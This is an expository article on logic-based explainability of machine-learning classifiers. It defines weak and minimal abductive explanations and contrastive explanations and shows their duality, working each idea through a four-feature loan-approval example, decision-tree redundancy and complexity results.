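# Weak abductive explanations of classifier decisions, feature relevancy and contrastive explanations

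## Classifiers, decisions and the questions an explanation answers

A classifier is a function that sorts inputs into classes. Banks use classifiers to approve or reject loans, hospitals use them to flag patients for surgery, and universities use them to screen applications. Many classifiers are produced by machine learning and may consist of millions of fitted numbers or hundreds of small decision trees that vote. A person can learn very little from inspecting these about why the bank turned down a particular applicant. Explainable artificial intelligence tries to supply such reasons. In one branch, called formal or logic-based explainability, an explanation must be provable from the function the classifier computes.

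Explanations of single decisions come in two broad kinds, called feature selection and feature attribution in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026). Feature selection presents some properties of the input as enough for the decision. Feature attribution gives every property a number for its relative importance. Abductive explanations, weak or minimal, are a form of feature selection.

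### Features, classes and instances

The formal literature shares a small vocabulary, set out in full in Marques-Silva's *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022). A classifier has features numbered 1 to m. Each feature i takes its value from a domain Dᵢ, for example {0, 1} for a yes/no question or {0, …, 10} for a grade. The feature space D₁ × D₂ × … × Dₘ is the set of all possible inputs, each with one value per feature. The classifier is a function κ from the feature space to a finite set of classes. By definition, κ is not constant, since a classifier that gives every input the same class leaves nothing to explain. An instance is a pair (v, c), where v is an input and c = κ(v) is its class. Some authors use "instance" for the input alone and "decision" for the class.

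The definition leaves out how the classifier arrives at its class. Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018) start from this point in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*. In their main example, a probabilistic model admits a student whenever the computed probability of admission is at least 0.50. Students with probabilities of 0.5642 and 0.9971 are both admitted, and the function κ records only the class, not the margin. κ also doesn't indicate whether the class is correct, so a formal explanation gives the reasons for the classifier's decision even when that decision is a mistake.

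### A loan decision

Suppose a bank approves a loan (class 1) if the applicant has income and savings, or income and a clean credit record, or a guarantor and a clean record. It rejects everyone else (class 0). The features are 1 income, 2 savings, 3 guarantor and 4 clean record, each with the domain {0, 1}, where 1 means that the applicant has the item. In symbols, κ(x) = 1 exactly when

(x₁ ∧ x₂) ∨ (x₁ ∧ x₄) ∨ (x₃ ∧ x₄),

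where ∧ stands for "and" and ∨ for "or". The function comes from Huang, Cooper and colleagues (2022), in *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations*, who define it over four nameless binary features; the loan story only gives the features a meaning. With four yes/no features the feature space has 2⁴ = 16 inputs, few enough to list.

| 1 income | 2 savings | 3 guarantor | 4 clean record | Class | Grounds for approval |
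|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | guarantor and record |
| **0** | **1** | **0** | **0** | **0** | |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | guarantor and record |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | income and record |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | income and record; guarantor and record |
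| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | income and savings |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | income and savings; income and record |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | income and savings |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | all three |

The row in bold is the applicant whose case needs explaining. She has savings and nothing else, and the bank rejects her, so the instance is ((0, 1, 0, 0), 0).

Explaining her rejection with a set of features amounts to giving a rule. In his course *Logic-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Marques-Silva (2024) writes such rules in the form IF condition THEN class, where the condition lists some features and their values in the instance. The instance supplies the values, so the feature numbers are enough to identify the rule. The set {1, 3} stands for "if the applicant has no income and no guarantor, then reject". All four rows of the table that match this condition have class 0, so the rule holds. The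 set {2} stands for "if the applicant has savings, then reject". This rule fails because the bank approves five of the eight applicants with savings.

A rule can be true of the classifier without explaining its decision about this applicant. The table shows that the classifier rejects anyone with neither savings nor a clean record, but she has savings, so that rule does not apply to her.

### Why this class, and why not another

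In formal explainability, "Why did the bank reject her?" and "Why did the bank not approve her?" have different answers, though they sound like the same question. Marques-Silva assigns "Why?" questions to abductive explanations and "Why not?" questions to contrastive ones.

A weak abductive explanation answers "why this class?" It is a set of features whose values, once fixed, guarantee the class whatever values the other features take. The pair {1, 3} is an example. A weak contrastive explanation answers "why not another class?" It is a set of features that can be changed, with all the others kept as they are, so that the class changes. For the rejected applicant, {1} is an example, because giving her an income and changing nothing else makes her (1, 1, 0, 0), whom the bank approves. So is {3, 4}, because a guarantor and a clean record together would get her the loan, though neither would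 alone.

Lack of income alone, however, does not answer the "why" question, since the applicant (0, 0, 1, 1) also has no income and gets the loan. The rejected applicant's missing guarantor and blemished record do not force a rejection either, since (1, 1, 0, 0) has the same two problems and gets the loan. The answers to the two questions differ because a "why" answer must hold in every row that matches the fixed values, while a "why not" answer needs only one row with a different class.

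The choice between an abductive and a contrastive explanation depends on who is asking. Someone who wants the loan next year will care about what could change, and Marques-Silva notes that a contrastive explanation can also answer a "How?" question about how to change the features so that the outcome changes. An auditor who wants to know what the bank's rule relied on in this case will find the guarantee from an abductive explanation more useful.

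### Where the approach came from

Marques-Silva traces the current work to two research teams that started independently. Shih and colleagues introduced prime-implicant explanations, or PI-explanations, in 2018. An implicant of a yes/no function is a combination of feature values that guarantees the output "yes", and it is prime if removing any value would break that guarantee. To find the implicants, Shih and colleagues first compiled the classifier into a decision diagram, a graph in which each path leads from feature to feature and ends in a class. In one case, they explained a classifier that infers the party of a member of the US Congress from 16 votes. For one Republican there were 30 PI-explanations, and the shortest fixed nine votes.

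A compiled diagram can grow exponentially with the number of features. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, avoided this by encoding the classifier as a set of constraints and using a general-purpose solver to answer questions about it. They took the name from abduction, the form of reasoning, usually credited to the philosopher C. S. Peirce, that looks for hypotheses from which an observation would follow. In the loan case, the background theory is the bank's rule, the hypotheses are "income is 0", "savings is 1" and so on, and the observation is the rejection. Logical abduction also requires the hypotheses to be consistent with the theory, and here they are, because the applicant satisfies all of them at once. Létoffé and colleagues still proved in an appendix that these explanations match logical abduction, because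 the link had become disputed.

Ignatiev and colleagues use the same voting record. They trained four neural networks on the data and found explanations of only three to five votes. They call the result impressive, but it is weak evidence for the method because the networks and the earlier classifier compute different functions, so their explanations can't be compared by length to show an improvement.

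Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, renamed PI-explanations "sufficient reasons" and used them to define other notions, including the complete reason, which joins all the sufficient reasons for a decision with "or". They also proved that every decision has at least one sufficient reason. Darwiche and Ji (2022), in *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations*, equate sufficient reasons with both PI-explanations and abductive explanations, and Darwiche (2023), in *Logic for Explainable AI*, also treats "abductive explanation" as a synonym for "sufficient reason".

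### The complaint about heuristic explainers

These papers were a response to tools that were already popular, of which LIME and Anchor are the usual examples. LIME, as Shih and colleagues describe it, samples new inputs close to the original and fits a simpler, readable model to the classifier's behaviour on them. Anchor looks for a subset of the input's values under which the classifier is highly likely to return the same class, given some probability distribution over the remaining values. A PI-explanation is the limiting case in which the probability of returning the same class is exactly 1.

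Ignatiev and colleagues object that heuristic methods don't guarantee how close their explanations are to minimal. Marques-Silva makes the more serious charge that the explanations are often unsound, and cites one that fits both a declined loan application and an approved one. The loan example shows how this can happen. If all 16 inputs are equally likely, "no income" goes with rejection in six cases out of eight. A method that accepts 75 per cent could report it as the explanation, though it would also be true of two applicants who were approved. Darwiche and Hirth treat the output of LIME and Anchor as approximations of sufficient reasons. They call an approximation "optimistic" if it leaves out something needed, as this one does, and "pessimistic" if it contains a whole sufficient reason plus something superfluous.

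The charge is strongest when a user mistakes a likely rule for a certain one. "No income, 75 per cent" is correct as a statement about probabilities. The formal approach also needs a complete description of the classifier, whereas LIME needs only to run it. And its early explanations were not always readable. For small networks that distinguished pairs of handwritten digits, the explanations that Ignatiev and colleagues computed kept on average about 64 per cent of the 784 pixels, or some 500 pixels, which is too many for a person to take in as a reason. On tabular data with 9 to 32 features, the explanations kept on average 60.5 per cent of the features.

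### Degrees of difficulty, and solvers

Sixteen rows are easy to check by eye, but 32 yes/no features produce more than four billion rows, so any general method has to reason about the classifier without listing them. Computer scientists group yes/no problems by difficulty into complexity classes, four of which matter here.

- **P** contains the problems that a program can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input.
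- **NP** contains the problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that a program can check in polynomial time. "Does the bank approve anyone without income?" is of this type, as the applicant (0, 0, 1, 1) proves the "yes".
- **co-NP** is the mirror image, where every "no" has a short proof. "Does lack of income guarantee rejection?" belongs here, and the same applicant proves the "no".
- **The second level of the polynomial hierarchy** contains problems with one more layer. Its main class, Σ₂ᵖ, covers questions of the form "is there a choice such that, for every response, something holds?" An example is "is there a set of two features that guarantees this class?" Somebody may propose a set, but checking the proposal can itself be a co-NP problem.

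A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class translates into it efficiently, and complete if it also belongs to the class. Nobody has found a polynomial-time method for any NP-complete problem, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

Satisfiability (SAT), the best-known NP-complete problem, is the problem of deciding whether a formula built from "and", "or" and "not" can be made true by some choice of values for its variables. Marques-Silva uses it to show how much the difficulty of a question about a classifier depends on the classifier's form. Deciding whether any input receives class 1 is easy for a single decision tree, because one can find a leaf labelled 1 and trace the path back to the root. For a random forest, a set of trees that decide by majority vote, the same problem is NP-complete. Given a formula made of n clauses that must all hold, one can build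 a tree for each clause that votes 1 when the clause is true, and add n − 1 trees that always vote 0. The forest then returns class 1 only if all n clause trees vote 1, so any input that receives class 1 gives values that make the formula true.

A solver is a program designed to solve problems of this kind. A SAT solver takes a formula over true/false variables and returns a satisfying assignment or reports that none exists. An SMT solver (for "satisfiability modulo theories") does the same for formulas that may also contain, for example, arithmetic on whole or real numbers. A MILP solver (for "mixed integer linear programming") solves systems of linear inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers, and can also find a solution that minimizes a given linear expression.

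To test whether a set of features guarantees a class, one uses a solver to search for an input with the same values for those features but a different class. For {1, 3} in the loan case, the solver searches for an approved applicant with x₁ = 0 and x₃ = 0. None exists, because every ground for approval involves income or a guarantor, so {1, 3} guarantees the class. For {1} alone, the solver finds a counterexample, an approved applicant with a guarantor and a clean record. Neural networks must first be translated into linear constraints that a MILP solver accepts. Ignatiev and colleagues did this by giving each neuron an extra 0/1 variable that records whether its output is cut off at zero.

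Theorists often treat the solver as an oracle, a black box that settles one such question per call, and measure a method by the number of calls it makes. Each call can still be slow. Marques-Silva argues that people worry too much about NP-hardness, since modern SAT solvers routinely handle formulas with millions of variables. But success on many practical formulas doesn't guarantee success on the next one. In 2018 experiments on handwritten digits, a MILP solver needed about 53 seconds per explanation, while the SMT solvers that Ignatiev and colleagues tried produced none within an hour. Létoffé and colleagues report better encodings since then, and polynomial-time methods for finding a single explanation for several families of classifiers.

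## Weak and minimal abductive explanations

When the solver looked for an approved applicant with no income and no guarantor, it found none, so {1, 3} passed the test. That test is the definition of a weak abductive explanation, or weak AXp. Write 𝔽 for the feature space. A set X of features is a weak AXp of the instance (v, c) if

∀x ∈ 𝔽. (∀i ∈ X. xᵢ = vᵢ) → κ(x) = c.

This means the classifier assigns class c to every input x that has the same value as v on each feature in X.

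The set of all features is always a weak abductive explanation, because only v itself agrees with v on every feature, and its class is c. The empty set is never one. It places no condition on x, so it could guarantee c only if the classifier assigned c to every input, which the definition of a classifier rules out.

Adding features to a weak AXp always gives another weak AXp. If X is a weak AXp and X′ contains X, then any input that agrees with v on X′ also agrees with v on X, and therefore has class c. This property, called monotonicity, holds for every classifier. In the loan table, fixing one more feature can only remove matching rows, so if all the matching rows were rejections before, the remaining ones are too.

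The four loan features form sixteen sets. For the rejected applicant (0, 1, 0, 0), six of them are weak AXps:

{1, 3}, {1, 4}, {1, 2, 3}, {1, 2, 4}, {1, 3, 4}, {1, 2, 3, 4}.

Savings, feature 2, belongs to three of the six weak AXps, although having savings did not contribute to the applicant's rejection. The full set of features is always a weak AXp, so every feature belongs to at least one, and belonging to one does not show that a feature matters. An abductive explanation, or AXp, is a weak AXp with no proper subset that is also a weak AXp. The applicant has two AXps, {1, 3} and {1, 4}, and neither includes savings. The definition of a relevant feature therefore refers to AXps rather than weak AXps.

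Terminology varies between papers. Huang and colleagues reserve "weak" for sets that are not minimal, so four of the six sets listed above would be weak AXps. Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Decisions in ML Models*, call all six abductive explanations, since they use the term for every sufficient set and add "subset-minimal" when they need it. Some papers also write an explanation as a set of feature-value pairs, such as {(income, 0), (guarantor, 0)}. The pairs include the feature values, which otherwise have to be read from the instance. For example, {1, 3} explains this applicant's rejection, but not the approval of someone who has all four items, because income and a guarantor alone do not secure the loan.

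### Minimality one feature at a time

A weak AXp is an AXp if none of its proper subsets is a weak AXp. A set of 20 features has 1,048,575 proper subsets, but because of monotonicity, only the 20 obtained by removing a single feature need to be checked. Every smaller subset is contained in one of these 20, and any set of features that contains a weak AXp is itself a weak AXp. So if none of the 20 is a weak AXp, no smaller subset is either.

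Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, put both requirements into one formula. Its first half is the definition of a weak AXp, and its second half is

∀t ∈ X. ∃x ∈ 𝔽. (∀i ∈ X ∖ {t}. xᵢ = vᵢ) ∧ κ(x) ≠ c.

So for each feature t in the explanation, some input shows why t has to stay. In {1, 3}, the approved applicant (1, 1, 0, 0) shows why income has to stay, since she also lacks a guarantor. The approved applicant (0, 0, 1, 1) does the same for the guarantor.

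This leads to a simple method for finding an AXp, often called the deletion algorithm. It starts with all the features and goes through them in any order. It drops a feature for good if the current set would still be a weak AXp without it, and otherwise keeps it. Here are two runs for the rejected applicant.

| Step | Order 1, 2, 3, 4 | Order 4, 3, 2, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | {2, 3, 4} fails, as the bank approves (1, 1, 0, 0): keep 1 | {1, 2, 3} holds: drop 4 |
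| 2 | {1, 3, 4} holds: drop 2 | {1, 2} fails, as the bank approves (0, 1, 1, 1): keep 3 |
| 3 | {1, 4} holds: drop 3 | {1, 3} holds: drop 2 |
| 4 | {1} fails, as the bank approves (0, 0, 1, 1): keep 4 | {3} fails, as the bank approves (1, 1, 0, 0): keep 1 |
| Result | {1, 4} | {1, 3} |

The algorithm never has to retest a feature it has kept. The feature was indispensable when the set was larger, so by monotonicity it remains indispensable after the set shrinks. The order in which the algorithm tests features determines which AXp it returns, and any AXp can be obtained by testing its members last. Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues (2025), in *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification*, criticize existing methods for this dependence on order. Every result is still a correct AXp, but if a bank reports only {1, 4}, the applicant learns about her credit record and not about the guarantor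 because of the order someone chose.

### Subset-minimal and smallest

An AXp is minimal in the sense that no feature can be removed from it, but it need not have the fewest features. The loan example does not show this difference, because every AXp for each of the sixteen applicants has exactly two features. Suppose a second bank approves anyone who has either a guarantor or both income and savings. For an applicant with all three but no clean record, the AXps are {3} and {1, 2}. Neither income nor savings can be removed from {1, 2}, so it is subset-minimal, even though {3} is half its size. The deletion algorithm returns {1, 2} if it tries removing the guarantor first.

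Finding a smallest AXp requires comparing sets that don't contain one another, and monotonicity helps little with that. Ordyniak and colleagues report that even for a single decision tree, deciding whether there is an AXp with at most k features is NP-hard, although finding some AXp takes polynomial time.

### The cost of checking and finding

Checking whether a given set is a weak AXp is co-NP-complete in general. The problem is in co-NP if the classifier runs in polynomial time, because a single counterexample proves that the set is not a weak AXp.

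The problem is also hard, which can be shown by turning any formula φ over yes/no variables into a classifier. The classifier's features are the variables of φ and one extra feature w. It returns 1 if w = 1 or φ is true, and 0 otherwise. If φ is true when all its variables are 0, it is satisfiable. If not, the input in which every feature is 0 has class 0, and {w} is a weak AXp for that input exactly when no values of the other features make φ true. A fast method for checking weak AXps would therefore give a fast method for recognizing unsatisfiable formulas, which is a co-NP-complete problem.

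The check takes polynomial time for several families of classifiers. Huang and colleagues list decision trees, naive Bayes classifiers, monotonic classifiers and d-DNNF circuits, among others.

In a monotonic classifier, the classes and the values of each feature are ordered, and raising a feature's value never lowers the class. The bank's rule is monotonic because an extra item never turns an approval into a rejection. Checking a set takes two evaluations with its features fixed, one with all the other features at their lowest values and one with them all at their highest. If both return the class c, the classifier also returns c for every input in between. For {1, 3} the two inputs are (0, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 1), and the bank rejects both.

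A d-DNNF is a circuit of "and" and "or" gates in which negation applies only to individual features. The branches that meet at an "and" gate have no features in common, and at most one branch into an "or" gate can be true at a time. When some features are fixed, a single pass through the circuit can therefore compute the fraction of inputs with those values that receive class 1, multiplying fractions at each "and" gate and adding them at each "or" gate. If the result is 0 or 1, the fixed features guarantee the class.

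For a decision tree, the check goes through the paths that end in another class. One tree for the bank's rule tests the credit record first. If the record is not clean, it tests savings and then, for people with savings, income. If the record is clean, it tests income and then, for people without income, the guarantor. Three paths lead to approval.

| Path to approval | Features on which the rejected applicant departs from it |
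|---|---|
| no clean record, savings, income | 1 |
| clean record, income | 1, 4 |
| clean record, no income, guarantor | 3, 4 |

A set guarantees her rejection exactly when it contains at least one feature from each row. If it misses a row, she could follow that path to approval without a change to any feature in the set. Both {1, 3} and {1, 4} cover all three rows, while {3, 4} misses the first. (The same idea of hitting every way to change the class links abductive explanations to contrastive ones.)

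Finding an AXp by deletion takes one check per feature, so it takes polynomial time whenever a check does. For other classifiers, each check is a call to a solver. Plain deletion can't need exponentially many calls, although Labbaf and colleagues warn that existing methods might. In their own experiment, computing an AXp for a small neural network that predicts heart attack risk from 13 medical indicators took 13 calls, one per indicator, and 0.08 seconds on average.

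Ordyniak and colleagues use parameterized complexity to investigate where the difficulty comes from. A problem counts as tractable here if it can be solved in time at most f(k) times a fixed power of the input size, where k is a chosen parameter such as the number of trees in a forest. The running time may grow very quickly with k, but even large inputs are manageable when k is small.

For a single tree, making the explanation size k the parameter doesn't help much. One can try all sets of up to k features, but the exponent of the input size in the running time then grows with k, and there is evidence that no fundamentally better algorithm exists. For a majority vote of trees, finding even one AXp is co-NP-hard, even when every tree has constant size, because the number of trees can still grow. If both the number of trees and their size are parameters, finding even a smallest AXp is tractable.

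Decision sets can be harder to explain than trees. A decision set is a list of conditions, any one of which is enough for a class, with a default class for everyone else. The bank's three grounds for approval, with rejection as the default, form such a set. Finding one AXp for a decision set is co-NP-hard in general, even when each condition mentions only a constant number of features, but it becomes tractable when the number of conditions is a parameter. The bank's own decision set is easy because it is monotonic. Ordyniak and colleagues also prove a broader result for circuits with a constant number of majority gates, which covers smallest AXps too. The parameter in that result is rank-width, a measure of how simple the circuit's wiring is.

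### Redundant tests in decision trees

Decision trees are often considered interpretable because the path from the root to the leaf seems to explain each decision. Every input that satisfies the conditions on the path reaches the same leaf, so the features on the path form a weak AXp, but not necessarily an AXp. In the tree above, the rejected applicant's path tests her record, savings and income, which gives the weak AXp {1, 2, 4}. This set is not an AXp because it remains a weak AXp without savings.

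Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, examined how common such redundancy is. They looked at trees published in textbooks, surveys and research papers, trees that different learning algorithms produced from a wide range of datasets, and trees from tools that search for provably optimal and sparse ones. For each path, they checked whether its features formed an AXp and, if not, how many could be removed. They found redundancy almost everywhere, including in the optimal sparse trees. Four of their worked examples, all from trees that other authors had published, give an idea of its size.

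| Tree | Features on the path | Features that suffice | Redundant share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe, optimal sparse tree | 5 squares | 2 | 60% |
| Whether a user reads a post | length, thread, author | length, author | 33% |
| Textbook tree with categorical features | texture, root, surface, colour | texture, root, surface | 25% |
| Recidivism | prior offences, age, juvenile crimes | prior offences, age | 33% |

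In the tic-tac-toe tree, the path fixes five squares of the board. When two of those values are kept, all eight combinations of the other three give the same class. The four trees were chosen as illustrations, so the shares are not averages, but the second and third come from ordinary teaching examples that were not designed to make decision trees look bad.

A better learning algorithm can't always remove the redundancy. Izza and colleagues prove that for some functions, even a tree of the smallest possible size has a path whose redundant part is arbitrarily larger than the explanation. For example, suppose a bank divides 20 features into ten pairs and approves anyone who has both features in at least one pair. For any tree that implements this rule, there is a possible applicant who has the first feature the tree tests in each pair but lacks the second, except in the pair the tree finishes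 last, where he has both. The tree has to test all 20 features for this applicant, because approval and rejection both remain possible until it finishes the last pair. Yet that pair alone guarantees approval. Izza and colleagues also show that only a very restricted class of functions has trees free of redundancy, and they consider such functions unlikely to arise in practice.

Izza and colleagues conclude that decision trees should not count as interpretable if interpretability means short explanations. Marques-Silva also questions the practical value of learning optimal interpretable models at all. In medicine, one of the cases that Izza and colleagues mention, an unnecessary condition may distract a physician from the symptoms that matter. But their conclusion depends on equating interpretability with short explanations, and a path of five tests is still short enough to read. The path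 also records how the tree reached its decision. An AXp leaves this out because it depends only on the function, and would be the same for any other tree that computes it. The study does refute the common assumption that everything on the path was needed for the decision. Its algorithms remove redundant features in polynomial time, and their running time is negligible in practice.

An AXp for the applicant can also include features that are not on her path. The set {1, 3} explains her rejection, even though her path does not test feature 3, whether she has a guarantor. Izza and colleagues therefore distinguish path-restricted explanations, which use only features on the path, from unrestricted ones. The applicant has one path-restricted AXp, {1, 4}.

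### The dispute over the word "abductive"

Labbaf and colleagues object that earlier work on formal explanations has "misused" the term abduction. In their view, abduction proper is not restricted to samples, whereas an abductive explanation of a classifier always starts from one input and can only use that input's values.

*Formally Explaining Neural Network Classification*, a survey by Kolárik, Fedyukovich and colleagues from the same group, defines the wider notion. Given a background theory T and an observation O, a solution is any formula φ that is consistent with T and, together with T, implies O. If T is "x > 0" and O is "x + y > 0", then "y = 10" is a solution, and so is the much weaker "y ≥ 0". In the loan case, there are solutions that are not AXps. One is "no income, and either no guarantor or no clean record", which combines the applicant's two AXps. Another is "no savings and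 no clean record", which guarantees rejection but isn't true of her.

Létoffé and colleagues reply with a narrower definition, also standard in logic, from work by Eiter and Gottlob in 1995. Under this definition, an abduction problem includes a fixed list of hypotheses, and a solution is a selection from that list. The translation of a classifier's decision into such a problem generalizes the hypotheses and observation from the loan case. For each feature i, a hypothesis hᵢ is true exactly when xᵢ = vᵢ, and the observation o is true exactly when the class is κ(v). The theory contains these definitions and a logical description of the classifier. As in the loan case, any selection of hypotheses is consistent with the theory. Together with the theory, the selection implies o exactly when the selected features guarantee the class. The solutions are therefore the weak AXps, and the subset-minimal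 solutions are the AXps. Létoffé and colleagues carry out this translation for yes/no features and two classes, and describe the extension to richer logics as straightforward.

The proof shows that AXps are a case of logic-based abduction. It doesn't rebut the complaint that they are a very restricted case, and the survey by Kolárik and colleagues treats them as a special case of the general problem. There is still disagreement about whether the restriction is a good one. It has an obvious merit for somebody who wants reasons for her own rejection, since every AXp is true of her.

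### Exact values and intervals

The restriction matters more when features are numbers. Izza and colleagues give an example from the recidivism tree, for a person of 25 with two prior offences. The AXp consists of prior offences and age, and read literally it covers only people of exactly 25 with exactly two prior offences. The tree's conditions support the much broader statement that two or three prior offences and an age of at most 25 are enough. Using single values loses nothing for yes/no features and little for unordered categories, but Izza and colleagues call it too restrictive for ordered ones. The problem is worse with continuous measurements, because hardly anyone else will share the exact values. Labbaf and colleagues point out that the inputs covered by such an explanation form a region with zero volume.

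The standard remedy is an inflated explanation. It replaces each exact value in an AXp with a set of values, usually an interval, that is as large as possible while the class remains guaranteed. The condition xᵢ = vᵢ becomes xᵢ ∈ Sᵢ, where Sᵢ contains vᵢ. Izza and colleagues similarly replace exact values with the conditions on a tree's path. They prove that the new conditions preserve monotonicity, so testing features one at a time is still enough.

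Inflation makes the result depend on feature order again. Kolárik and colleagues use a tiny neural network with three inputs between 0 and 4, and the input (1, 1, 3). The AXp is {1, 3}, which fixes x₁ = 1 and x₃ = 3. The network's arithmetic shows that x₁ and x₃ guarantee the class, whatever x₂ is, exactly when 6x₁ + 5x₃ ≥ 16. If x₁ is widened first, its lower bound can drop to 1/6, but the lower bound of x₃ must then stay at 3. If x₃ is widened first, its lower bound can drop to 2, but the lower bound of x₁ must then stay at 1. Neither result can be widened further, and neither contains the other.

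The example also shows that intervals can't follow a sloping boundary, because the rectangle they define can touch it only at a corner. Labbaf and colleagues therefore propose space explanations, which may be any formula that guarantees the class, including inequalities that combine several features. They derive these formulas from the solver's proof that the input cannot change class. Their method, Craig interpolation, extracts a more general condition that still rules out the other classes.

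On the heart-attack network, AXps freed 38 per cent of the features from their exact values, with about 8 conditions each. Using intervals raised the share to 79 per cent, with about 9 conditions, and took 40 solver calls. Space explanations freed every feature with a single call, but needed 51 inequalities on average. Removing all the superfluous inequalities left 4 to 6 for the three middle variants of the method, but took roughly 8 to 17 seconds per explanation instead of 0.04. This full reduction timed out on the two larger networks in the study.

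## Contrastive explanations and their duality with abductive ones

Weak contrastive explanations, which answer the question "why not another class?", have a definition much like that of weak abductive ones. A set Y of features is a weak contrastive explanation, or weak CXp, of the instance (v, c) if

∃x ∈ 𝔽. (∀i ∉ Y. xᵢ = vᵢ) ∧ κ(x) ≠ c.

This means that some input x, called a witness for Y, has the same value as v on every feature outside Y but a different class. For the rejected applicant (0, 1, 0, 0), the witness for {1} is the approved applicant (1, 1, 0, 0).

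A contrastive explanation, or CXp, is a weak CXp with no proper subset that is also a weak CXp. The rejected applicant has two CXps, {1} and {3, 4}. Like weak AXps, weak CXps are monotonic, because a witness for a set is also a witness for every larger set. Confirming that a weak CXp is minimal again requires only trying to remove one feature at a time.

| | Weak AXp X | Weak CXp Y |
|---|---|---|
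| Features that keep their values | those in X | those outside Y |
| Features that may vary | those outside X | those in Y |
| Condition | every resulting input has class c | at least one resulting input has another class |
| Minimal sets for the rejected applicant | {1, 3} and {1, 4} | {1} and {3, 4} |

The features in a weak CXp can change, but not all of them have to. The set {1, 2} is a weak CXp because the bank would accept the applicant if she gained an income and kept her savings. If she gained an income but lost her savings, she would become (1, 0, 0, 0), and the bank would still reject her. In a CXp, every feature has to change, because if a witness kept the old value of some feature, the set would still be a weak CXp without that feature. With yes/no features, a CXp therefore has exactly one witness, in which all its features have flipped.

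### What a user can conclude

The AXp {1, 3} guarantees the rejection whatever happens to the applicant's savings and credit record. The CXp {1} means that an income would get her the loan, but only if everything else stays the same. If she spends her savings while looking for a job, the income alone will not be enough.

When features have more than two values, a CXp also does not specify which new values would change the class. Darwiche and Ji give the example of a university applicant with a low SAT score, a medium grade average, a failed essay and a failed interview. One CXp for her rejection consists of the grade average and the essay. She would be admitted with a high average and a good essay, but not with a low average and a good essay, although both features have changed. In *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026) note more generally that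 a CXp enables a change of class but does not guarantee one. They define another kind of explanation, the conjunctive counterfactual, that does. A simpler precaution is to show the user a witness along with the CXp, since the solver has to find one anyway.

### The complement rule

A set Y is a weak CXp exactly when the remaining features are not a weak AXp. To see why, let X be the set of features outside Y. If X is not a weak AXp, then some input agrees with v on X and has another class:

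A set of features X fails to be a weak abductive explanation for the prediction κ(v) = c exactly when some point x in the feature space 𝔽 agrees with v on every feature in X but is assigned a different class:

¬[∀x ∈ 𝔽. (∀i ∈ X. xᵢ = vᵢ) → κ(x) = c]  ⟺  ∃x ∈ 𝔽. (∀i ∈ X. xᵢ = vᵢ) ∧ κ(x) ≠ c.

The features outside X then form a weak contrastive explanation, because changing only those features can change the prediction.

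The right-hand side is the definition of a weak CXp for Y, because "in X" and "not in Y" mean the same thing.

The rule holds in the loan example. The rejected applicant has six weak AXps, whose complements are {2, 4}, {2, 3}, {4}, {3}, {2} and ∅. She could not get the loan by changing only the features in one of these complements. The other ten of the 16 feature sets are weak CXps. Eight of them contain income, and the other two are {3, 4} and {2, 3, 4}.

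The rule does not pair AXps with CXps. The complement of the AXp {1, 3} is {2, 4}, which is not a weak CXp, but adding feature 1 or feature 3 would make it one.

A single solver call can therefore test both X and the remaining features. If the solver finds no counterexample, X is a weak AXp. If it finds one, the remaining features are a weak CXp, and the counterexample is the witness. Deciding whether a set of features is a weak CXp is thus in NP for any classifier that runs in polynomial time.

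The rule also explains why Darwiche and Ji call CXps "necessary reasons". If every feature in a CXp changes, the features that stay the same no longer guarantee the old class. The classifier may still predict that class, but only with support from the new values. The university applicant with the low average and the good essay is an example, because her SAT score and failed interview would not guarantee a rejection by themselves.

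### Minimal hitting sets

A hitting set of a collection of sets shares at least one element with each of them, and it is minimal if none of its proper subsets is also a hitting set. In *From Contrastive to Abductive Explanations and Back Again*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) proved that the AXps of an instance are exactly the minimal hitting sets of its CXps, and vice versa. The complement rule gives a short proof.

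1. Every weak AXp X hits every weak CXp Y. If they had no feature in common, the witness for Y would agree with v on all of X and still have another class, so X would not guarantee c.
2. Every set X that hits all the weak CXps is a weak AXp. If it were not, the features outside X would be a weak CXp by the complement rule, and X does not hit that set.
3. A set that hits all the CXps also hits all the weak CXps, because every weak CXp contains a CXp. So the weak AXps are exactly the hitting sets of the CXps, and the smallest sets by inclusion on each side, the AXps and the minimal hitting sets, coincide.

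Likewise, a set of features Y is a weak CXp exactly when it shares a feature with every weak AXp. If Y shares no feature with some weak AXp, then changing Y leaves the features in that weak AXp fixed, so the class cannot change and Y is not a weak CXp. Conversely, if Y is not a weak CXp, then the features outside Y form a weak AXp, which shares no feature with Y.

For the rejected applicant, a set that hits both CXps, {1} and {3, 4}, must contain income and either the guarantor or the clean record. The minimal such sets are her AXps, {1, 3} and {1, 4}. Conversely, a set that hits both AXps must contain either income or both the guarantor and the clean record, so the minimal ones are her CXps.

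The decision tree for the bank's rule had three paths to approval, and the rejected applicant differed from them on the feature sets {1}, {1, 4} and {3, 4}. Dropping {1, 4}, because it contains {1}, leaves {1} and {3, 4} as her CXps. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) proves that this method finds all the CXps for a yes/no tree in polynomial time. Darwiche and Ji add that an instance can't have more CXps than the tree has leaves with another class.

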